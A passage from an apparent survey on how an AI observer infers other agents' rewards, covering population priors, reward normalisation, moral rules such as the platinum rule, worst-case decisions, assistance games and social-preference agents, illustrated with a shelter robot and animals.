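The log-odds compare action *a* with a fixed reference action. All the agents share the patterns φ, and each has its own weights w. The program can therefore estimate the pond's reward for an agent that never goes there, based on agents that do. It converts each pattern into a reward once and then mixes the results, so it doesn't have to repeat this heavy computation for every agent. A new agent adds only k weights to estimate.

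With 128 simulated agents and 500 decisions from each, Tran and colleagues measured how well the estimated rewards correlated with the true ones in states where the observer had not seen that agent:

| Method | Driving | Navigation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Each agent separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four groups of agents | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

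Assuming that all the agents had the same reward worked poorly, as it had for Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. The shared-pattern method was also 4 to 13 times faster than the same kind of calculation run separately for each agent. But it has no equivalent of the reserve, so if a newcomer cares about something that none of the patterns captures, no choice of weights can represent the newcomer's reward.

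*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines a few demonstrations of a new task with many demonstrations of related tasks. The method averaged a success rate of 81.2 percent across nine navigation and manipulation tasks, compared with 40.7 percent for the best imitation method. PEMIRL averaged 11.0 percent because its training on many tasks used up too much of a fixed budget. In a block-stacking task, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight did not.

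Many newer methods still assume that the new agent comes from a familiar population. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the dynamics differ between tasks, but all tasks share the same states and actions. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends Yu and colleagues' approach to large crowds of agents and draws new cases from the same distribution as the old ones. *CooT* (2025) presents a model that uses a record of recent interactions to adapt to unfamiliar partners without retraining, but its test partners came from the same initial pool as its training partners.

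Considering a broader range of agents might help an observer handle a new kind. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) starts by training a prediction model on 200,000 simulated matches between random players of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) asks a language model to write many short programs that could explain an agent's behaviour. In principle, code can represent any agent's decision rule, but the language model may never propose the right program. Both approaches model what agents do, so an observer that cares about an agent's welfare would still have to infer its reward.

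### Putting rewards on a common footing

Before pooling rewards from different kinds, the observer has to make them comparable. It can't separate the scale of an agent's rewards from the agent's consistency β by watching choices alone, and differences in β could produce all the variation in the shelter example. Suppose all four kinds value being picked up at −4, but their values of β are 1, 0.75, 1.25 and 1. An observer that assumes β = 1 for every kind will estimate −4, −3, −5 and −4. It will then mistake differences in consistency for differences in preferences when it forecasts how much the fifth kind's preferences might differ.

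Potential shaping causes a similar problem. Suppose two kinds behave identically at the fork, but researchers using different anchors have recorded reward B for one and reward C for the other. The pooled estimates for the cushion are 2 and −3, with an average of −0.5 and a variance of 12.5. The robot would expect new kinds to differ widely in how much they value the cushion, although both known kinds prefer it to the charger by 2.

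Some methods make this worse by adding shaping on purpose. Liu and Zhang's reward includes a bonus for moving closer to situations the expert visited. Apart from discounting, this bonus is potential shaping. It makes training easier, but an observer shouldn't pool it with other rewards as if it described what the expert wants.

The usual solution is to impose the same convention on every agent. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require each reward function's values to be non-negative and add up to 1, which separates the rewards from β. Animals with rewards B and C would both get 0 for the charger and 1 for the cushion, with β = 2. Tran and colleagues instead require a chosen weighted average of the rewards in each state to equal the same fixed number for all agents. With equal weights and an average of 0, both animals would get −1 for the charger and 1 for the cushion.

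These conventions make choices comparable, but they assign the same reward level to an animal that enjoys the fork and one that hates it. Tran and colleagues also assume in their guarantees that the true rewards satisfy the convention, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

In the shelter example, the robot by convention counts staying on the floor as 0 for every kind of animal. If the fifth animal finds the cold floor painful, it might value being picked up at −4, like the others, but the floor at −6. The robot would see the animal climb into its arms and infer a reward of +2 for being picked up. It would then conclude that this animal, unlike any it had met, enjoyed being held, when the real difference was how the animal felt about the floor.

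### Which familiar kinds does the newcomer resemble?

The forecast also depends on which kinds the observer pools. Suppose the shelter robot knows two more kinds that like to ride on people's shoulders and value being picked up at +1 and +3. The robot should expect about +2 if the newcomer resembles these two, and −4 if it resembles the original four. Pooling all six gives −2, which doesn't describe any of them well.

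Observing the newcomer reduces the error in the forecast. The six kinds vary so much that the forecast has a variance of about 12, so behaviour that suggests a reward of +2 raises the estimate to +1.7. The choice of comparison group therefore matters most when the observer has seen little or none of the newcomer's behaviour.

Before a new animal acts, the robot may have only its appearance to go on. Appearance can be informative, since animals with similar bodies often face similar dangers, but it can also mislead. A robotic dog may look like a dog but have no feelings about being picked up. Once the newcomer starts to act, the robot can compare its behaviour with that of each known kind, as ToMnet does with species. The robot should also reserve some probability for the newcomer being none of these kinds, or it will choose the closest match even when that match is poor.

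### Compared with starting from oneself

A population prior needs observations of several kinds of agent, preferably made in varied environments and comparable across kinds. Own-reward projection needs no data about other agents, so it may be the only one of the two methods available to an agent that has never encountered another.

Projecting the observer's own reward onto a newcomer fails when the two differ in a way that matters. A population prior can still work then, if the newcomer resembles the known kinds of agent. For example, a robot that doesn't mind being carried can learn that four kinds of animal do, and infer that a fifth probably will too. The spread of rewards across the population also gives some idea of how wrong the forecast could be, which a single projected reward does not.

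The two priors can fail together. Suppose the robot estimated the rewards of all four familiar kinds by starting from its own reward and correcting it. Wherever their behaviour was uninformative, each estimate still contains the robot's original guess. The four estimates will agree closely there, and in the hierarchical model this agreement will count as evidence that all kinds are alike. The robot would then become more confident in its original guess without having learned anything to support it.

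*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It trains an agent to infer goals and beliefs from its own past behaviour, then applies the same skill to other agents without further training. Like Self Other-Modeling, it projects a way of acting onto others, not a reward.

The observer could also count itself as one more familiar kind. If the shelter robot values being picked up at +1, adding itself to the original four changes the forecast from −4 to −3 and raises its variance from 0.83 to 6.6. If the newcomer then climbed into the robot's arms, the robot's estimate would be +1.3. Including its own reward mainly shows the robot that kinds can differ more than the four animals suggested.

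## How should an uncertain estimate of another's reward guide action?

Even a perfect estimate of the animal's reward would not determine how much the robot should care about it. Bussmann and colleagues call working out another agent's situation "empathy" and deciding whether to behave differently because of it "ethics", and they treat the two as separate problems. For example, a ranger who predicts poachers well in order to stop them has solved only the problem of empathy.

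Suppose the robot now controls a door into the corridor, and the animal is outside. Letting the animal in reduces the robot's reward by 0.5, perhaps through lost charging time, and staying out is worth 0 to the animal. The robot has seen the animal choose the cushion on three earlier visits, so it assigns probabilities of 0.78 to reward B, 0.20 to C and 0.02 to A. A visit is worth 1.76 to the animal under A or B and −3.24 under C, so its expected value to the animal is 0.78.

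### The golden, silver and platinum rules

Bussmann and colleagues discuss three moral rules that a program could follow. Each rule puts a different quantity in the place of the animal's reward:

- The golden rule is to treat others as you would want to be treated. The robot counts R_robot(swap(s), a), the reward it would get in the animal's place.
- The silver rule is not to do to others what you would not want done to you. The robot counts min(0, R_robot(swap(s), a)), which keeps only its own negative rewards.
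- The platinum rule is to treat others as they want to be treated. The robot counts E[R_animal(s, a) | choices], the animal's average reward under the posterior.

With a selfishness weight of 0.5, opening the door scores 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (the value of a visit to the animal), while keeping it shut scores 0.

| Rule | Value of a visit to the animal | Score for opening | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
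| Golden | 1.76 | +0.63 | Open |
| Silver | 0 | −0.25 | Keep shut |
| Platinum | 0.78 | +0.14 | Open |

The golden rule needs no observations of the animal, so the robot can use it at a first meeting. But a robot following it would treat every animal the same way, including one that hates the fork.

The silver rule forbids harm but never requires help, so a robot that follows it won't give up any reward to let the animal in. The robot still projects its own rewards onto the animal. Neither place at the fork is bad for the robot, so it would let in an animal with reward C if it gained anything by opening the door. The robot could instead count only the negative part of its estimate for the animal. This part averages −0.63 because the animal might have reward C, and opening the door then scores −0.57. Either version needs a meaningful zero point, because adding a constant to every reward can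 change which rewards are negative.

The platinum rule comes closest to serving the animal, but it needs the most information. The robot has to know the zero point and scale of the animal's rewards, as well as the differences between them. The animal's choices at the fork reveal only the differences, and only if the robot knows β, so the figure of 0.78 depends partly on the robot's prior.

### Counting several agents

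Empathic DQN accounts for only the nearest other agent. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a later version could average its estimates over all other agents, which would make it utilitarian. It could also use the lowest estimate, which they compare to suffering-focused utilitarianism.

Other rules depend on how well agents are doing relative to one another. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) describe two that are common in research on groups of learning agents. Both give each agent a running score in which rewards count for less as they get older.

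Social value orientation comes from psychology. It expresses the balance between oneself and others as an angle:

angle = arctan(average score of the others / own score).

At 45 degrees, the agent and the others are doing equally well. The agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. Mohamed and colleagues use a simpler version, which adds the agent's own score times the cosine of the angle to the others' average score times the sine. Apart from its overall scale, this is the same weighted sum as before, and 45 degrees corresponds to a selfishness weight of 0.5.

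Inequity aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The agent maximises

own reward − a × (how far others are ahead, on average) − b × (how far it is ahead of others, on average).

The rules can disagree even when the robot knows every reward. Suppose it chooses between two plans that affect itself and two animals. Under the first plan, the robot gets a reward of 4 and the animals get 6 and 0. Under the second, all three get 3.

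| Rule | Score, first plan | Score, second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (σ = 0.5), average of the animals | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Weighted sum (σ = 0.5), minimum of the animals | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Target angle of 45 degrees, penalty of 10 per radian | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Inequity aversion, a = b = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The plan that gives the robot more is better by the average, because the animals average 3 under both plans. It is worse by the minimum, because one animal gets nothing. It is also worse by the angle, but only because the robot gets more than the animals' average. A plan that gave the animals 6 and 0 would be acceptable by the angle if the robot got 3.

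Rules that compare agents' rewards can also favor lowering one agent's reward when nobody benefits. If the robot's reward is 1 and an animal's is 5, inequity aversion with a = 0.5 gives a score of −1. Reducing the animal's reward to 1 raises that score to 1, whereas a weighted sum with weights of 0.5 would fall from 3 to 1.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines selfishness and fairness in one formula:

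u = (σ r_self^ρ + (1 − σ) r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 the formula gives the weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For rewards of 4 and 1 with σ = 0.5, it gives 2.5 at ρ = 1, 1.6 at ρ = −1 and 1 in the limit. The formula can fail for negative rewards, so the paper handles positive and negative rewards separately.

### Expected value or the worst case?

Under the platinum rule, opening the door scores +0.14 on average, so a robot that maximises expected value lets the animal in. A robot that scores each option by its worst candidate reward gets 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−3.24), or about −1.9, and keeps the door shut. Taking the minimum over candidate rewards guards against being wrong about a single agent, whereas taking the minimum over agents protects whoever is worst off.

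If the robot's probabilities are accurate, maximising expected value does best over many such decisions. Keeping the door shut would deny the visit to an animal that has about a four in five chance of enjoying it. But the probability of C comes from the prior odds between B and C, which more visits to the fork cannot correct. Opening the door is the better choice only if the probability of C is below 0.25. A robot that initially thought B only twice as likely as C would give C a probability of 0.33 after the same three visits and keep the door shut.

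The worst-case rule doesn't need those odds, but it is very sensitive to which rewards the robot considers. Keeping the door shut seemed cautious only because the robot had assumed that staying outside was harmless. Suppose the robot adds a candidate that has C's rewards inside but makes staying outside worth −5. Keeping the door shut now has a worst case of −2.5, compared with −1.9 for opening it, so a robot following the rule opens the door, even if it thinks the new candidate has a one in a billion chance of being right.

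A compromise is to maximise expected value but give harm to the animal more weight than benefit. Here, the robot would keep the door shut if it gave harm more than about 1.4 times the weight of an equal benefit. That seems more reasonable to me than either extreme, though observation can't determine how much extra weight harm should get.

### Finding out before acting

The robot may not have to decide immediately. If it knew the animal's reward, it would open the door under A or B, for a score of 0.63, and keep it shut under C, for a score of 0. Its average score would be 0.51, compared with 0.14 if it opened the door without knowing the reward, so learning the reward first would raise the average by up to 0.37.

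An unreliable answer can be almost as useful as a reliable one. Suppose the robot watches whether the animal waits at the door or walks away. The animal has been inside before, and under the softmax choice model it waits with probability 0.89 under A or B and 0.05 under C. If it waits, the probability of C falls to about 0.01 and opening the door has an expected score of 0.59. If it walks away, the probability of C rises to 0.68 and the robot keeps the door shut. Watching first gives an average score of 0.43, so the robot should do it if the delay lowers the score by less than 0.29.

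Under softmax, no behaviour ever rules out C completely, so a robot following the worst-case rule would keep the door shut however often the animal waited. A more workable version of the rule would ignore candidates that are less than, say, 5 percent likely. The robot would then keep the door shut at first and open it once the animal had waited.

Learning whether the animal has reward A or B would be useless, because the robot would open the door in both cases. A robot that gave C zero probability would have no reason to check for it. An overconfident prior therefore leads to wrong guesses and makes the robot less likely to test them.

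### Assistance games

Researchers study such decisions as assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_human, a_assistant; θ),

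but only the human knows θ, which describes the goal. The assistant chooses its actions to maximise the expected total of this reward, given what it has seen so far. Its success depends on the human's real goal, so it has a reason to learn about that goal before doing anything costly.

Assistance games rule out selfishness by assuming that the assistant has no reward of its own. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the human can act to inform the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what an action reveals then depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the human's action in each round but never the preference behind it. An animal that doesn't know the robot is trying to help may not deliberately signal to it.

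Assistants can learn to seek information without a programmer telling them how. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of agents to collect objects on a small grid. One type of object was worth 1 and the other −1, and only one agent, the principal, was told which was which. When the assistant could see only neighbouring squares, it followed the principal until a move showed which type to collect. In another test, the assistant was also told half the time, so the principal had less reason to reveal this information unprompted. The assistant learned to prompt the principal by moving into its view, and the principal responded by stepping towards the object only if it was worth collecting.

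Ten people then took the principal's place and averaged 4.2 per game with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12 percent of games, the assistant inferred the wrong type of object and collected it throughout. Without those games, the average with the assistant was 4.7, about the same as for two trained agents. Woodward and colleagues think the assistants had adapted too closely to their training partners' signals. This would be a bigger problem with a new kind of agent, whose signals may be nothing like a familiar partner's.

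Laidlaw and colleagues tested a much larger game, in which an assistant helps someone build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in a version of *Minecraft*. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then plans with those predictions. With a simulated person, it built 26 percent of the house and cut the person's own actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. It could also learn from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it broke the other extra blocks.

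### When is a question worth asking?

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the calculation from the door to assistants based on language models. Their program, REVOIR, asks a question only if

expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program then simulates the user's answer in each case and estimates how much that answer would improve the result.

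In one test, REVOIR planned household tasks, such as making breakfast, for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 percent of a new user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked questions. Without the examples, it only matched that assistant's score, though it asked an eleventh as many questions. The examples, which serve as a population prior, therefore seem to explain REVOIR's higher score.

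In a second test, on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version designed to learn as much as possible about what the user meant. That version was about as accurate but asked more questions. REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Likewise, if the animal can leave whenever it likes, letting it in is a low-risk way to find out whether it wants to be there, but if the door locks behind it, the robot has more reason to check first.

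These results come from users simulated by language models, and REVOIR evaluates questions only one step ahead. It also requires a number for how much each question burdens whoever is asked, which is easier to set for a person reading a sentence than for an animal kept waiting in the cold.

### Self-Referenced Social Preferences

Most earlier agents with social preferences could read one another's rewards directly, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed and colleagues hide those rewards. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but only its own reward. It handles the others as follows:

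1. It trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this model to another agent's observations and actions, which gives the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
3. It keeps a running total of these estimates for each agent.
4. It feeds the totals into a social preference, such as inequity aversion, social value orientation or simple benevolence, which values the others' average.

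The agent can add the result to its own reward, or it can leave its reward alone and change the policy update so that an action gets more credit when things go well for the others. Some versions that change the reward also have the agent look ahead and estimate how well the other agent is likely to do from its current position.

Mohamed and colleagues used three games in which selfish agents fail to cooperate. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point of reward for pulling a lever, and if enough agents pull it together, everyone at the door gets 10. In Clean Up, agents eat apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten.

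With five agents in Escape Room, the best possible total is 17. Selfish agents got about 0, while the best self-referenced agents and agents that could see the true rewards reached 17. The Clean Up results show more clearly who benefits. They are in apples per episode, averaged over eight runs with five agents.

| Preference | Source of the others' rewards | Total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
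| None | none | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Own model, added to the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Own model, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Own model and look-ahead, added to the reward | 1,353 | 252 |
| Inequity aversion | Own model, in the policy update | 590 | 40 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards ate the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent got nothing. The self-referenced agents that looked ahead and were averse to inequity shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and ate only 12 percent fewer apples in total.

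Agents that used estimated rewards did better than agents that saw the true rewards, but the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that projected rewards are better than true ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong penalty for being better off, agents that see the true rewards stop eating. The look-ahead corrects this by crediting the cleaner with future apples. It roughly doubled the self-referenced agents' total, so without it they would have scored below the 964 in the table.

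The look-ahead can also fail. When agents could see only part of the map, inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead and had no memory stopped collecting apples, even though their reward estimates were still accurate. Benevolent agents that used the policy update kept cooperating.

True rewards were more useful in Commons Harvest. Seven selfish agents collected 211 in total, while benevolent self-referenced agents collected 416 and benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657. But one agent got most of the 657, and the poorest got less than 1.

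In Escape Room, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had agents track everyone's estimated returns over many episodes and value their own gains less when they had been ahead. With five inequity-averse agents, this raised the poorest agent's return from −1 to 1.3 but lowered the total return from 17 to 13. The agents now shared the job but failed to coordinate their turns, so often too few or too many pulled the lever.

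All these agents had the same rewards, so projection was accurate by design. In another test, two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The self-referenced agents still left the poorest agent better off than agents with true rewards did. Under inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent's reward was 224, compared with 117. But no group shared the apples according to how much each agent valued them. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the reward.

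Agents that could see the difference in values ignored it too, so we can't tell from this test how much harm projection does when the difference matters. The test was also mild because every agent liked apples, and an agent that disliked them would be a much harder case. When agents' rewards come from different events, Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent use its own reward model as a prior for the other's and correct it with IRL. This is still only a suggestion, and it is essentially the combination that Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2019.

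### Rewards have no common scale

A serious objection to all these rules is that they add or compare rewards that may not be in the same units. Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first prisoner cooperates and the repeat offender betrays them, the first gets three years and the repeat offender gets five. The first prisoner looks better off when we compare years, but got their worst possible result, while the repeat offender got their best.

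They propose measuring each agent against its own range:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score so far) / (highest score so far − lowest score so far).

In the example, the betrayed prisoner gets 0 and the other gets 1. Demir and colleagues also tested learning agents in Commons Harvest, where half of them earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, they attacked the high earners to close the gap. An improved method that included rescaling removed both problems, but it also gave some agents stronger social preferences and changed what they knew about one another, so rescaling may not fully explain the improvement.

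Rescaling, like the conventions for pooling rewards from different kinds of agent, discards information that matters for welfare. It makes rewards B and C identical, along with the rewards of an animal that barely cares which place it gets. Giving every agent the same range, like giving everyone one vote, may be fair, but it doesn't measure how much each agent has at stake.

Whether the robot opens the door or keeps it shut, its choice implies a view of how the animal's reward trades off against its own, so it can't avoid comparing the two. But it often needs only a rough estimate of the scale of the animal's rewards. At a selfishness weight of 0.5, opening the door is right as long as the animal's rewards are at least 0.64 times as large as the robot assumes. If opening the door didn't affect the robot's own reward, only the sign of the animal's average reward would matter. The robot can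 work out how large an error in its estimate of the scale would change the decision, and be more careful when a small error would.

### Should every reward count?

A robot that applied the platinum rule only to Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver would help that driver hit other cars. The assistant in an assistance game would do the same if the human wanted to hit cars, because it shares the human's goal. Inferring the driver's reward more accurately would only make the robot more effective at helping with the collisions.

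One reply is that the robot should count the victims' rewards too. If a collision is worth 2 to the driver and −20 to the person in the other car, the total is −18 and the robot should refuse. This works in most ordinary cases, but it makes the victim's safety depend on how much other people enjoy the crash. If it were also worth 2 to each of ten spectators, the total would be +2. Using the minimum over agents instead of the total would still protect the victim. So would the silver rule, if the robot applied it to its estimates of everyone's rewards, because the robot would then count the victim's loss and ignore the others' enjoyment.

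Another reply is to leave out any reward that an agent gets from other agents' losses. Villin and Dimitrakakis's model separates an agent's own reward from its altruism level, so the robot could serve the agent's own reward and ignore the altruism level when it is negative. This would deal with a driver who wants to hurt people, but not with one who simply enjoys the crash, since the model would treat that enjoyment as part of the driver's own reward.

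Bussmann and colleagues suggested using labels to decide which rewards to project. Those labels could also help here, by letting a designer prioritise avoiding physical harm over enjoyment. But the designer would be making a moral judgement that isn't in the data.

That judgement should be narrow. A robot that ignored every wish it found strange would be following the golden rule again, and might keep pulling fish out of ponds. There is a stronger case for excluding only wishes for others to be worse off, but a robot that has seen an animal with only one companion may mistake selfishness for spite, and could then deny the animal something it needs.
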